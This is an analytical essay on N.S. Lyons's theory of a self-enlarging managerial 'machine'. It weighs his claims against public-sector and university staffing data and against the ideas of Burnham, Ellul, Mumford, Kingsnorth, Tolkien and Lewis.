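# N.S. Lyons on technological civilization as "the Machine"

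## Lyons's account of a managerial machine that keeps growing

N.S. Lyons is the pen name of Nathan Levine, an American writer on politics and China. He published *The Upheaval*, a Substack newsletter about political, cultural and technological change. He had earlier worked at the Asia Society in New York, according to the sinologist Geremie Barmé, who reprinted and attacked one of his essays in China Heritage's *Ready Player One*. Ford (2026) also lists visiting fellowships at the Heritage Foundation and at the Danube Institute, a conservative think tank in Hungary. Lyons disclosed his real name on 6 June 2025, the day the *New York Times* ran an opinion essay of his, and eight days later he told readers that he was suspending the newsletter. UnHerd, a British magazine, reported that he was taking a senior policy role at the US State Department and had a book contract with Basic Books. The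 British publisher Swift Press also has a page for him, *N. S. Lyons*, which gives no book title or publication date.

Lyons describes modern society as a machine run by managers, meaning administrators, executives, consultants and credentialed experts. He thinks they hold the real power in business as much as in government. He calls their outlook managerialism, the belief that experts should measure, manage and control everything, including people. He also thinks the machine tends to grow because the people who run it gain from enlarging it.

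### How he uses the word

The longest statement of the theory is "The China Convergence", an essay of more than 29,000 words from August 2023. Lyons argues that China and the United States, though rivals, are moving towards the same system of rule by technical administrators. In the extract that UnHerd printed, Lyons (2023) uses "machine" in two ways. He says managers believe that with enough science one can control a society like a machine. He also calls the regime itself a "managerial machine", into which China's rulers want to fit a new kind of citizen. His example is jaywalking. He recalls that everyone in Chinese cities did it when he visited in the 2000s, but now cameras recognise offenders, billboards display their faces and the fine goes to their bank. He is less reliable on China's social credit system, which he presents as a plan to give each person one overall score. When he wrote,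 the system was a patchwork of court blacklists, local pilot schemes and company records.

"American Strong Gods", a February 2025 essay reprinted by China Heritage, also uses the word, but in a narrower sense. Lyons argues that after 1945 Western leaders feared political passion and tried to replace political conflict with the procedures of courts, expert commissions and bureaucracies, so that government would run as predictably as a machine. He also calls the federal state that Franklin Roosevelt built a machine, and says nobody dared to jostle it before Donald Trump.

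Lyons uses the word most broadly in a speech given in Ottawa on 3 May 2025, *Managerial Bureaucracy’s Threat to Democracy and Humanity*. Lyons (2025) describes an "organizational machine" that managers keep going, a world remade to run like a machine, and frightened people who surrender to "the machine" in return for security. The word is lower-case in all three texts. A guest, Jeff Shafer, wrote the newsletter's November 2024 piece "Machine Antihumanism", where the word is capitalized only because it is in a title. "The Machine" as a proper name is the English writer Paul Kingsnorth's term. Lyons uses the machine as one image among others (in October 2024 he preferred the image of cancer), and his testable claims are about managers.

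### From Burnham's managers to the doom loop

Lyons credits the theory to James Burnham, an American political writer and former Trotskyist. In *The Managerial Revolution* (1941), Burnham argued that control of industry was passing from its owners to the people who ran it, namely plant superintendents, production engineers and the heads of government bureaus. They had power because production would stop without them.

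Lyons's managers are a different crowd. They include human resources staff, diversity officers, activists and academics, and Lyons told his Ottawa audience that their business "is not producing or building anything". That leaves him with a puzzle Burnham did not have. If these people produce little, how did they come to run everything? His answer is a process he calls the managerial doom loop. Putting together the Ottawa speech and an earlier text, the reply to a fellow conservative that Lyons, in *The Post-Cold War Apotheosis of Liberal Managerialism*, posted in October 2024, it goes like this:

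1. Industry produced organisations on a new scale, such as mass armies, national bureaucracies, corporations and public school systems. These really did need specialists in planning and procedure.
2. The bigger and more complicated an organisation gets, the more of these specialists it needs. Managers therefore gain from size and complexity, and even from inefficiency, since somebody has to deal with it.
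3. Every new hire adds to the weight of managers as a group. Eventually they set the organisation's direction, whoever its owners or elected heads may be.
4. They then look for work outside it, arguing that more and more activities need professional handling. Training people for the new posts takes further managers.
5. Where no such work exists, they make some. They declare that a thing families, churches or neighbours have always done is a problem, and turn it over to experts.

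The French sociologist Jacques Ellul had earlier written that technique augments itself, but in Lyons's account the interests of a class of people drive the loop of growth.

Lyons says that insurance against the risks of life is one of the functions that have moved from communities to managers. He doesn't develop the example, but sick pay is a fair illustration. In the nineteenth century, many British and North American workers paid weekly dues to a friendly society or a lodge. When a member fell ill, the others paid him a benefit and visited him at home, partly to check that he really was in bed. The loop begins when reformers notice that one town has a lodge and the next has none, and propose a national scheme. The scheme needs rules on who qualifies, clerks to apply them, doctors to certify illness, an appeals office and auditors. Workers stop paying the lodge because they already pay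 for the scheme out of their wages, and the lodge closes. When the scheme later fails somebody, the only remedy is another rule and another official, because the neighbours who used to help are out of the habit.

Lodges often refused the old and the chronically ill because a small fund could not cover them, and the people they turned away would tell this story differently. A national fund can cover them, and voters wanted one. Lyons partly concedes this near the end of the Ottawa speech, where he says that citizens have "practically demanded" bureaucratic control over their lives. The concession is bigger than he makes it sound, because if the public asks for management, the self-interest of managers is only part of the cause, and the loop may slow down when the public stops asking.

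### Do the numbers bear it out?

Lyons says in the speech that one in four Canadians works for the government and that the public sector accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of national output. Statistics Canada's labour force survey counts around 4.5 million public-sector employees, which is about a quarter of all employees, a bit over a fifth of everyone in work, and roughly one in nine Canadians. The first figure is therefore right if "Canadians" means employees. The count also includes nurses, schoolteachers and postal workers, most of whom are not managers by any definition.

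The second figure is weaker. Canadian governments at all levels spend somewhat over 40 per cent of GDP, but much of that is pensions, benefits and interest, which households and lenders spend as they please. Governments spend a little over a fifth of GDP on their own staff and day-to-day purchases. The total gets near 60 per cent only if one adds things like tax breaks and regulated private industries.

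The size of Canada's federal public service is a better number for his purposes, because it is a much closer measure of administration itself. The service grew from about 257,000 people in 2015 to about 368,000 in 2024, far faster than the population, and then shrank by about 10,000 over the next year.

He also claims that administrative posts in any sector, from education to the military, have exploded exponentially over half a century. American universities are probably his best case. Using federal data, Paul Weinstein of the Progressive Policy Institute found that between 1976 and 2018 the number of full-time administrators rose by 164 per cent, other professional staff by 452 per cent, full-time faculty by 92 per cent and students by 78 per cent. Administrators therefore grew by about 2.3 per cent a year, against 1.6 per cent for faculty. For every ten administrators to a given number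 of professors in 1976, there were nearly fourteen in 2018. That is a real shift, but "explosion" seems too strong a word for it. The other professionals grew much faster, but they include computing staff and student counsellors as well as the office-holders Lyons dislikes.

The American federal government, the organisation Lyons most often accuses of endless growth, fits his theory badly. Including postal workers, it employed about three million civilians in 2024, not many more than in 1970, though the population had grown by around two-thirds. Lyons could answer that contractors, state agencies and grant-funded charities now do much of the work, and he'd have a point, since he thinks the line between public and private has dissolved. UnHerd also reported that the government shed 59,000 jobs between January and June 2025. Lyons says that managers multiply without end "if left to their own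 devices", so a president's cuts don't refute him, but they do suggest that the people at the top have more control than step 3 allows.

Even where administration has grown, other causes could explain the growth. One is demand, since older and richer populations want more health care and schooling, and both need organising. Another is what economists call cost disease, after work by William Baumol and William Bowen in the 1960s. A string quartet still needs four players, as it did in 1800, while a factory needs far fewer workers than it once did. Over time, workers and money therefore shift towards services whose productivity hardly rises, whatever their managers want. This accounts well for the growth of teaching and nursing, but it does much less to explain why the number of administrators would grow faster than the number of teachers in the same university.

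Regulation may explain more of that gap. A law on student privacy or research safety obliges a university to hire people who can show that it complies. Lyons would say that managers write such laws to create these jobs. But legislatures often pass them after an accident or scandal, when voters are pressing for action. Showing who first pushed for a law would require studying the history of each case, which Lyons doesn't attempt.

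A case in which the work shrank but the number of managers still grew would be stronger evidence for the loop. The British naval historian Cyril Northcote Parkinson offered one in 1955, in the half-serious essay that introduced Parkinson's law. Between 1914 and 1928, the Royal Navy's capital ships in commission fell by two-thirds and its officers and men by nearly a third, while the number of Admiralty officials rose by 78 per cent. Parkinson's explanation was close to step 2: an official wants subordinates, and officials make work for one another. Some of the increase may reflect a navy that had become technically harder to run, but the Admiralty is decent evidence that the mechanism exists, though not that it drives a whole civilisation.

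Haywood, a right-wing American reviewer who shares most of Lyons's politics, raised a different difficulty in The Worthy House's *On N. S. Lyons’s “The China Convergence”* (2023). He noted that Lyons expects complexity to cause failures that managers cannot fix, which is in tension with a forecast of ever tighter control. Lyons answers in his essay that managers meet each failure with more management until the regime loses its legitimacy. That could be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, since growth and breakdown would both support it.

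Haywood also noticed that Lyons quotes George Orwell as prophesying a planned, centralised society that would be neither capitalist nor democratic, but omits that Orwell was summarising James Burnham's thesis before criticising it. In the essay, "Second Thoughts on James Burnham", Orwell complained that Burnham was always "predicting the continuation of the thing that is happening". Burnham had expected Germany to win the war because he was writing while it was winning. The same objection applies to anyone who predicts that administrative growth will continue because it has continued for a few decades.

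### The beliefs that go with the interests

Lyons does not think self-interest is the whole story. The rise of the managers was also, he says, a deliberate philosophical project that came out of the Enlightenment, and it has a creed. He lists six beliefs in the Ottawa speech. "The China Convergence" has seven, as Daniel Witt sets them out in Salvo's *A Tyranny of Managers*:

- Technocratic scientism: science can fully explain society and human nature, so those who know the science should direct both.
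- Utopian progressivism: the right management can produce a perfect society, and history is heading there.
- Meliorism: no evil is a permanent part of human life, only a problem that awaits its solution. (The Ottawa list leaves this one out.)
- Liberationism: inherited customs, ties and institutions hold people back, and progress means freeing people from them.
- Hedonistic materialism: people will be completely happy once they have enough goods and enough psychological satisfaction.
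- Homogenizing cosmopolitan universalism: human beings are interchangeable, so one best system suits every country.
- Abstraction and dematerialization: the world should conform to theory, and data are easier to reshape than places and things.

Such a creed would suit people who manage for a living. If every evil is solvable, managers will always have work. If old ties are chains, the family or parish that might have done that work has no standing to object, and universalism rules out exemptions for any particular place. Lyons emphasizes this convenience, which shows that managers have a motive to believe these things, but not that the beliefs are false or how many managers hold them. He offers no survey of what administrators think, and few would endorse the list as he words it.

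Lyons draws some of his historical evidence from Woodrow Wilson, who wrote on public administration as a professor in 1887. He quotes Wilson's description of the public as "a clumsy nuisance, a rustic handling delicate machinery". In the original, Wilson applies the phrase to public interference in the daily details of administration, and in the next sentence he calls public criticism of the broad lines of policy altogether indispensable. Wilson wanted to give experts room to work without excluding voters.

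China is a difficult case for the creed. Lyons calls the Chinese regime "hard" managerialism, because it relies openly on force, and the Western kind "soft", because it prefers to manipulate opinion. According to Salvo's summary, the Chinese version replaces hedonism and cosmopolitanism with collectivism and sacrifice for the whole. Haywood challenged Lyons on this point in The Worthy House. Beijing has cracked down on pornography and video games and has nothing like the American movement for diversity and inclusion, so the progressive ideas of American managers look to him like an accident of American history. He thinks Lyons underrates left-wing ideology as an independent force. Lyons is less concerned with where the ideas come from, and writes that the regime found "woke" ideology lying about in the universities and picked it up as a hammer. But if managers can take up whatever creed is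 available, the list of seven describes one group of them at one time, and the theory has to rest on the doom loop alone.

### Why he puts banks and corporations on the inside

Lyons sees corporations as part of the managerial system, whereas many conservatives see the market as something bureaucracy threatens. He lists the corporation among the mass organisations that needed managers from the start, and he counts bankers and multinational executives among the ruling class along with civil servants. He thinks they are united by shared training and a shared interest in more management, and that who employs them matters much less.

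His main example in 2023 was the closing of bank accounts. The British bank Coutts had dropped Nigel Farage, the politician who campaigned for Brexit, and internal papers listed his views among the reasons. Lyons asks why a private firm would turn away a paying customer, and answers that banks belong to a "managerial economy" inside something like China's party-state, in which no institution can safely be neutral. He cites the Canadian government's freezing of protesting truckers' accounts, and a clause that PayPal tried to quietly add to its user agreement allowing it to take $2,500 from customers who spread misinformation. He also cites the environmental and social scores that investors use to decide which companies get capital.

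The Canadian case is the strongest of these, since a government gave the order. The Farage case partly weakens his argument. The bank apologised and senior people resigned, which is not how a party-state treats its opponents, and Lyons can only call it an exception. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority then questioned the banks and reported in September 2023 that it had found none that closed accounts mainly over political views, though it wanted to check further. Money-laundering rules also offer a more ordinary explanation for many closures. They make banks liable for their customers, and checking a politically prominent customer costs much more than dropping him. Lyons could fairly reply that the state is still governing through private firms.

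In "Actually Existing Postliberalism", an essay in the religious conservative magazine *First Things*, the political theorist Nathan Pinkoski traces how that arrangement came about. After the Cold War, he writes, Western governments drew private finance into foreign policy. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government used the banks to isolate terrorist groups and later whole countries. Officials under George W. Bush predicted that banks would comply once their reputations were at stake. The same concern appeared in the Coutts file as "reputational risk".

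Lyons answered Pinkoski at a seminar in Palo Alto in June 2024 and posted the text that October. He accepted Pinkoski's history but disputed his interpretation of it. Pinkoski had looked at the decisions of bankers and security officials, and Lyons thought this risked mistaking consequences for causes. He saw liberalism, communism and fascism as three rival forms of managerialism. In his account, war destroyed fascism, the Soviet Union collapsed, and after 1989 the liberal managers had no competitor left, so they extended to the whole world what they had been doing at home. He considered the resulting surveillance of the world's bank accounts "essentially inevitable". Pinkoski's approach looks sounder here. He names officials, dates and documents, and those officials could have chosen differently. Lyons supports his claim of inevitability only with his comparison to cancer, which spreads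 by nature.

Their other disagreement was over the word "postliberal". Pinkoski holds that liberalism depends on the separation of state and society, so a regime that merges them is no longer liberal. Lyons replies that liberalism was always about liberation. To free individuals from church, guild, family and nation, the state has to break every group that competes for their loyalty, and it ends up managing the isolated people who remain. On Pinkoski's view, restoring the old separation could count as a liberal reform, but Lyons thinks liberalism dissolved it in the first place and says he can't see a time when liberalism ever stood in the way of that. Yet liberals wrote much of the law that protects churches, clubs and private property from the state. Alexis de Tocqueville, whom Lyons quotes in Ottawa on the danger of a mild administrative despotism, was himself a liberal, and he looked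 to voluntary associations to prevent it.

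## What Ellul, Mumford and Kingsnorth said, and where Lyons differs

Lyons holds a class of people responsible for the machine's growth. Three better-known critics of technological society explained it differently. Jacques Ellul blamed the pursuit of efficiency, the American historian Lewis Mumford blamed rulers' appetite for power, and Paul Kingsnorth blames a spiritual revolt. Lyons also thinks his theory has a spiritual side, and he comes much closer to Kingsnorth when he sets it out in an essay on J.R.R. Tolkien and C.S. Lewis.

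### Ellul's technique

Ellul taught the history and sociology of institutions at Bordeaux. He had discovered Marx as a student during the Depression, when his father was often out of work, and he kept Marx's habit of looking for the one fact that shapes a whole society. But he thought capital was no longer that fact. "Capitalism did not create our world; the machine did," he wrote in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954 and in English in 1964.

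Ellul saw the machine as only the most visible part of technique. *Confronting the Technological Society*, in The New Atlantis, quotes his definition of technique, which covers every method that people have reached by reasoning and that has "absolute efficiency", whatever they use it for. That includes advertising campaigns and filing systems as well as lathes.

People have always had methods, so Ellul distinguishes the technical operation from the technical phenomenon. A potter who fires his kiln the way his father did performs a technical operation. The technical phenomenon begins when someone compares the time and cost of several firing methods and makes everyone use the best one.

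Ellul often writes as if technique acted by itself, which makes his argument sound stranger than it is. He uses "automatism" to mean that once people have measured the results of two methods, they have nothing left to decide, just as personal preference has no bearing on whether four is greater than three. He uses "self-augmentation" to mean that techniques multiply without anyone planning the total, partly because they combine. Ten techniques make 45 possible pairs and twenty make 190, so even if most pairs are useless, the stock of useful ones can grow faster than the stock of techniques. Each technique also creates problems that people need more technique to solve. For example, factories drew workers into crowded housing, and the crowded cities then needed traffic engineers.

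The shipping container supports his argument well. Within a few decades of its introduction in 1956, ports in capitalist and communist countries had adopted it. Dockers' unions bargained over compensation, but hardly any major port continued to load cargo by hand.

But automatism works only when everyone agrees on what to measure. Concorde crossed the Atlantic in less than half the time of a Boeing 747 but burned several times as much fuel per passenger. Airlines judged efficiency by cost, while an air force might have judged it by speed. Ellul says much less about who chooses the measure, so a theory about managers could add to his.

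Ellul thought technique came to rule only in the nineteenth century, when five conditions came together: a long accumulation of scientific knowledge, a growing population, a stable but adaptable economy, a general intention to exploit technical possibilities, and what he called social plasticity. By this he meant that people had become willing to give up old taboos and the authority of family and local group. He considered social plasticity perhaps the most important condition, and also an effect of technique, since factory work broke up such groups wherever it spread.

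### Mumford's megamachine

As early as 1934, Mumford used "the machine", in lower case, as shorthand for the whole technological complex. In *The Myth of the Machine*, published in two volumes in 1967 and 1970, he argued that the first complex machine, which he called the megamachine, was made up of people.

Mumford's main example is the Great Pyramid at Giza. Egyptian workers cut, moved and set about 2.3 million blocks of stone with copper and stone tools, sledges and ramps. Mumford thought their real invention was organisation. The king, whom his subjects believed was a god, ordered the work. Priests supplied the astronomy and the calendar, scribes passed down commands and checked the results, and overseers trained labourers to work in gangs, where each man had a narrow task. Mumford also called this organisation an invisible machine, because its parts were people who went home when the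 work was over, leaving only the pyramid.

Archaeologists have since found considerable evidence for the role of the scribes. In 2013 a French-led team working on the Red Sea coast found papyri that include the logbook of Merer, an inspector whose crew shipped limestone to Giza for this pyramid. There is less support for the idea that the men were mere parts. Excavators near the site found bakeries and a large amount of cattle bone, and some gangs painted names like "Friends of Khufu" on the blocks. Many labourers probably had no choice about coming, but they ate well and seem to have taken some pride in their gang.

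Mumford argued that armies preserved the pattern after the ancient empires. It returned to civilian life from the sixteenth century on, with absolute monarchs, standing armies and clocks, and was complete again by the 1940s. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, had all the old elements. A president with wartime powers took the king's role, and physicists took the priests' role. At its peak the project employed about 125,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making.

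Mumford's "myth" is the belief that such a system can't be resisted and benefits those who don't oppose it. He thought rulers needed this belief as much as they needed the scribes. He therefore saw the desire for power as the driving force and efficiency as one of its tools. The pursuit of efficiency doesn't easily explain why rulers would build a tomb from 2.3 million blocks.

### Kingsnorth's Machine

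Kingsnorth is a novelist and former environmental campaigner who lives in rural Ireland and announced his conversion to Orthodox Christianity in 2021. *Against the Machine* (2025) collects essays that he began publishing online in 2021. Others used the name "the Machine" before him, and Mere Orthodoxy's *From Babel to Belonging* lists among them the novelist E.M. Forster, who wrote "The Machine Stops" in 1909. Kingsnorth clearly draws on Ellul and Mumford. The Philosophy of Education Society of Great Britain's *Book Review* names both among his sources, and he called the response to Covid-19 "pure technique, all the way down". According to The Worthy House's *Against the Machine* (2025), he takes from Mumford the idea that civilisations since Egypt have treated growth as sacred.

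On his website, Kingsnorth describes the Machine as a "techno-industrial culture" that is remaking people in its own image. In the book, he also calls it "a tendency within us, made concrete by power and circumstance". He thinks a culture needs people, place, prayer and the past. According to the summary accompanying *An Apostate Against the Machine-God* (Pinchbeck, 2025), he believes modern life has replaced these with science, the self, sex and the screen.

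The enclosure of English common land shows how technology, money and these losses might form one system. A family that grazed a cow and cut fuel on the common needed little cash. After Parliament let landowners fence the common, the family had to earn wages and buy its milk and coal, often in a mill town where nobody knew it. It now depended on money for what custom and neighbours had once provided. People without ties to a place also had less reason to object when a new industry was going to change it. Religion matters to Kingsnorth because it limited what people were allowed to do for gain. He thinks a society that gives up God goes on to worship something else, and says ours has enthroned the Machine, a sovereign "dressed up as mere 'economy'".

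The history of enclosure doesn't fit the religious part of Kingsnorth's argument well. England was thoroughly Christian when Parliament passed most of the enclosure acts, and many parish clergymen received land under them in exchange for their tithes. Mass unbelief came only long after the uprooting. Kingsnorth can reply that the trouble began much earlier, since he thinks Augustine and Thomas Aquinas helped separate humanity from nature, but that would mean Christianity helped build the Machine as well as restrain it.

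### Where the four disagree

| | What drives the growth | How central markets are | When it began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul | The search for the most efficient method | Secondary, since technique shapes capitalist and communist economies alike | Methods are as old as humanity, but technique took over in the nineteenth century |
| Mumford | Rulers' desire for power, and a myth that makes it look irresistible | Profit is a modern motive, but the pyramid builders did without it | Egypt in the third millennium BC, and again from the sixteenth century |
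| Kingsnorth | A spiritual revolt against limits | Central, because money has taken over the place of the sacred | Eden in myth, Egypt in history, the Industrial Revolution in its present form |
| Lyons | The interests and beliefs of managers | Firms matter as homes for managers, and markets as such matter little | The mass organisations of the industrial age, with beliefs from the Enlightenment |

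Ellul had read James Burnham, the source of Lyons's theory, and reversed cause and effect. According to Norton, in *Jacques Ellul and Technique*, Ellul held that what Burnham calls managerial action is really "technique applied to social, economic, or administrative life". On this view, a manager is whoever is applying technique, and his replacement would do much the same. Lyons thinks managers promote technique because it gives them work.

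Where management is wasteful, Ellul should expect a cheaper method to push surplus managers out, while Lyons should expect them to stay and multiply. The economists Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf found that in about 300 large American companies, the number of layers between the chief executive and the heads of divisions fell by about a quarter between 1986 and 1998. That fits Ellul's prediction, although the number of Americans who work as managers kept rising. The Admiralty, which added officials while the fleet shrank, fits Lyons's prediction, and so do American universities. The pattern is rough, but the doom loop seems to run best where nobody loses money by it. If so, market competition slows the machine more than either Lyons or Kingsnorth allows.

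Mumford's account of Egypt is hard to reconcile with Lyons's dates, because planners and record-keepers directed a large workforce to build the pyramids thousands of years before the Enlightenment. China, the subject on which Lyons made his name as an analyst, provides another example. After the state of Qin unified the country in 221 BC, its officials standardised the script, the weights and the width of cart axles, and conscripted labour on an enormous scale. Rule by administrators evidently doesn't require a belief in progress or in liberating the individual. Lyons could correctly reply that modern managers reach into schooling, health and family life in ways that Qin officials could not, but that would make these beliefs a feature of one version of the machine rather than its cause.

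### What Lyons took from whom

Lyons is explicit about his debts to Burnham and Lewis, but nothing comparable ties him to Ellul, Mumford or Kingsnorth. He mentioned none of those three in his Ottawa speech, though he named Tocqueville, Lewis, the historian Christopher Lasch, the philosopher Leo Strauss and the German writer Ernst Jünger. That doesn't show he hadn't read them, and he certainly knew people who talked about "the machine". Jeff Shafer's guest essay for Lyons's newsletter, *Machine Antihumanism and the Inversion of Family Law*, began as a talk on surrogacy and family law that Lyons heard in October 2024 at a conference in New York State called "Meaning vs. the Machine". Shafer uses the phrase "machine logic" in the essay, but Lyons's introduction locates the danger within "the liberal managerial worldview", which is his usual vocabulary. Lyons's ideas do resemble Kingsnorth's,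 but the evidence that he borrowed them is weak.

Lyons wrote "A Prophecy of Evil: Tolkien, Lewis, and Technocratic Nihilism" in 2022. The next year, in a note to readers of his newsletter, The Upheaval, he paired it with "The China Convergence" and said that the two essays covered the spiritual and worldly sides of one phenomenon. He also said that when he began the newsletter he had thought the danger was chaos, but that he had come to think it was a false order imposed from above.

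Rod Dreher quoted the essay at length in The American Conservative's *Against The N.I.C.E. Conditioners*. The essay starts from Lewis's *The Abolition of Man* (1943), which attacks a school textbook for teaching that a man who calls a waterfall sublime is only describing his own feelings. If that holds for all judgements of value, Lewis says, then nothing in the world deserves awe or respect, and conscience is one more feeling. Only matter remains, which people may reshape as they like, and people are matter too. "Man's power over himself" therefore means the power of some people to remake the rest, and Lewis calls those who hold it the Conditioners. Since they have explained away every reason for preferring one aim to another, they can only follow whichever impulse is strongest. Lyons concludes that an attempt at pure objectivity ends in pure subjectivity.

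The argument is weakest where it moves from denying objective value to obeying appetite. David Hume thought morality rests on sentiments, including sympathy for others, and someone who agrees with him can still sincerely refuse to treat people as raw material. Belief in objective value doesn't reliably prevent such treatment either, as inquisitions and forced conversions show. The essay also fits poorly with Lyons's theory of managers. The managers in "The China Convergence" have a creed and expect to perfect society, while the Conditioners believe in nothing. Lyons could say that the creed decays into nihilism over time, and Lewis does treat nihilism as an end point. But the stage today's managers have reached would still matter a good deal, because a critic can appeal to the principles of someone who believes in human rights.

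Lyons takes his image of the would-be controller from Tolkien. Sauron, the dark lord of *The Lord of the Rings*, cannot bear the confusion caused by other creatures having their own wills, so he makes rings to master them. Lyons calls these rings "technological devices of total control". Tolkien called such things "the Machine". In a 1951 letter quoted by Baylor University (2024), he defined the term as the use of "external plans or devices" in place of a person's inherent powers, or even the use of those powers to dominate, by "bulldozing the real world, or coercing other wills". Joshua Hren builds on this definition in *Tolkien and the Technocratic Paradigm* (2016).

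Tolkien's definition would suit Lyons's argument. It includes plans, so it could cover an office equipped only with paper, and it makes the wish to dominate the test. Yet in the long passages that Dreher quotes, Lyons writes about Sauron and the rings without using Tolkien's word. He does write of "techniques of technological control", but he is explaining Lewis there. Lewis uses "technique" in a sentence that Lyons quotes, so the word doesn't show that Lyons borrowed from Ellul. Lyons demonstrably took the link between control and evil from Tolkien, but his lower-case "machine" needs no special source, since people have compared states and armies to machines for centuries.

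### Is the idea too broad?

In *The Cassandra of ‘The Machine’*, a review in The New Atlantis, Charles Carman found Kingsnorth's large claims "too vague to call either correct or incorrect". Kingsnorth describes the Machine as an impulse in the human heart, but also as a new god, the economy, the city and liberalism. Carman asks who is free of it if ambition and the wish for control are signs of it. A concept explains something when it rules other things out. Engineers who blame metal fatigue for a crash will drop the theory if they don't find certain cracks. It is hard to think of a discovery about modern life that would lead Kingsnorth to give up the idea of the Machine.

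Carman also complains that Kingsnorth glosses over disagreements with his own sources. His example is the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist, who wants people to rely less on the analytical half of the brain but praises science and reason, and warns against those who would abandon them. Kingsnorth also glosses over the disagreement between Ellul and Mumford. Ellul's account implies that a less power-hungry government would adopt the same techniques, while Mumford's implies that it might not, so a critic who uses both needs to say which he believes. Carman still doesn't reject the book. He compares its warning to a complaint of slow poisoning, which may be proved only after the victim has died. That is a fair reason to investigate a vague suspicion, though the investigation still has to identify a specific cause.

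Critics made similar complaints about the earlier books. At a 1962 conference in Santa Barbara, Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, suggested that Ellul's notion of technique was too broad. A hostile review, Reason's *The Technological Society*, charged that technique "creates its own context", so that no quotation could count against it. A reviewer of Mumford in The New York Review of Books thought his case persuaded people because they recognised their own experience in it and already saw that experience as a sign of crisis. This seems right about all these writers, and it explains why readers can find them so convincing yet be unable to say what would prove them wrong.

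The objection applies least to Ellul. His concept is very broad, but he ties it to the testable claim that where people can measure results, the more efficient method will prevail, whatever they believe. Mumford's megamachine is clearly defined when it means one organisation under one command, like the Manhattan Project. It becomes vague when he applies it to American society as a whole, where firms, courts and states constantly obstruct one another.

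Lyons's theory looks easier to test than Kingsnorth's because managers can be counted. Payroll records could refute Lyons's claim that administrators multiply faster than the work requires, and the evidence for it is mixed. But he loses much of this advantage when he widens the class to bankers, activists and academics, and more of it when he treats liberalism, communism and fascism as three forms of managerialism. The theory then covers nearly every large modern state, so it can't explain why some of them built labour camps and others built pension systems. The spiritual half of the theory is broader still. In "A Prophecy of Evil" the enemy is the Lie, which Lyons finds in traditions from Confucius to Tolkien, and no staffing figures could count as evidence against that.

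## Whether people can still steer or refuse the machine

Lyons thinks most people have lost the will to resist the machine, and he blames them nearly as much as he blames the managers. But he thinks they can still escape. Since 2023 he has proposed building rival institutions, using elected leaders to break the bureaucracy's power, and recovering religious faith.

### Fear and dependence

According to Lyons, managers want people to be predictable, because a plan works only if everyone behaves as the planner expected. In Ottawa, he said they would like to make human beings "maximally reliable and maximally pliable". Democracy frustrates them because nobody knows in advance what voters will want. Lyons compares the trust democracy requires to *wu wei*, the ancient Chinese ideal of letting things take their own course.

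Lyons thinks people give in because they are afraid. Officials and experts identify a danger and offer protection, and people hand over another decision in return. They then feel more helpless, so the next danger frightens them more.

The walk to school is a small example of such a spiral. Mayer Hillman and colleagues found that 80 per cent of English seven- and eight-year-olds went to school without an adult in 1971, but only 9 per cent in 1990. Parents worried most about traffic. A child who always goes by car doesn't learn to cross a road, so his parents have more reason to drive him, and their car adds to the traffic that worries other parents. But no manager had to start this spiral, and parents kept it going without much help from experts.

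Lyons takes his picture of where the Machine leads from the second volume of Tocqueville's *Democracy in America* (1840). Tocqueville feared a power that would be "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It would seldom need to hurt anyone, and it would see to people's needs and pleasures while keeping them in "perpetual childhood". Lyons uses Tocqueville's name for this, "administrative despotism", and says it is now fully developed.

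Tocqueville gave a different cause, and on his view managers met a demand that already existed. He thought that when ranks disappear, people no longer have a lord or a guild to depend on, and each is too weak to do much alone. They dislike owing anything to a neighbour, who is only their equal, but they don't mind turning to a state that stands above everyone. *Tocqueville on Servants, Servitude, and Impersonal Domination* (Halikias, 2025) describes it as a paradox that democrats who try to remove every remnant of rank become readier to accept impersonal domination.

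A state can evidently look after people without making them helpless. The Nordic countries have some of the most extensive public care in the West, and their citizens are politically and socially active. About 84 per cent of eligible Swedes voted in the 2022 general election, and a similar share of Danes voted in theirs. By comparison, two-thirds of eligible Americans voted in 2020, the highest American turnout in more than a century. Nordic people also join unions and clubs at high rates. Lyons, however, means more by self-government than voting and joining.

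His other guide is Ernst Jünger, whose book *The Forest Passage* (1951) is about how one person can stay free under a dictatorship. Jünger imagines a voter who marks "no" in a plebiscite that the regime will win with 98 per cent. The vote won't change the result, but the man has overcome his fear. Lyons calls Jünger an "anti-Nazi philosopher". Jünger never joined the Nazi party, and many readers took his 1939 novel *On the Marble Cliffs* as an attack on it, but the label leaves out that in *The Worker* (1932) he had welcomed a state that would mobilise everyone for work and war.

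Lyons therefore offers people who can vote their government out a remedy meant for people whom the police could kill. He would answer with the serious case of Romania, where the constitutional court annulled a presidential election in December 2024 after an outsider led the first round. Romanians voted again five months later, but without that candidate on the ballot.

### Who is answerable

In the Ottawa speech, Lyons argues that management grew because managers gain by enlarging their organisations, progressive thinkers set out to replace politics with expertise, and a timid public asked to be looked after. Two of these explanations also appear in a 2024 City Journal review of the columnist Auron MacIntyre's book *The Total State*, parts of which recur almost word for word in the speech. The reviewer calls the managers' triumph partly an "inevitable outcome" of industrial change and partly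 the result of a misguided urge to take decisions out of politics.

All three can be true at once. Suppose a university opens an office of student safety. The administrator who proposed it gets a bigger staff, she believes students need protection, and parents have been writing to ask for it. But the right response depends on which mattered most. If it was the bigger staff, nobody is especially to blame, and a cap on hiring might be enough. If it was her belief, her opponents should argue with her or replace her. If it was the parents, replacing her will achieve little, because they will write to her successor.

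The three explanations conflict when Lyons discusses the public. It is hard to blame people for being passive if managers engineered their passivity. But if people freely asked for management, the managers gave voters what they wanted, and his charge of oligarchy is much weaker. He could coherently argue that a free choice became a habit, as with a drug. He would then have to show roughly when the public stopped choosing, which he doesn't try to do.

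Lyons also comes close to excusing the managers. Lyons (2023) tells of an American whom Amazon shut out of his smart home after a delivery driver reported hearing a racist remark from the doorbell. Lyons asks why the company would bother, and answers, "Because they can; and so, under a managerial regime, they must." But Amazon restored the man's account about a week later, after concluding that he had done nothing wrong, so someone at the company evidently had a choice. Lyons's condemnation of the managers depends on their having one, because it makes no sense to condemn people for what they couldn't help doing.

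### What he wants people to do

Lyons ended "The China Convergence" by calling for "counter-revolution" against managerialism. Tree of Woe's *Managerialism*, a sympathetic newsletter post, remarked that he had not said how to carry it out.

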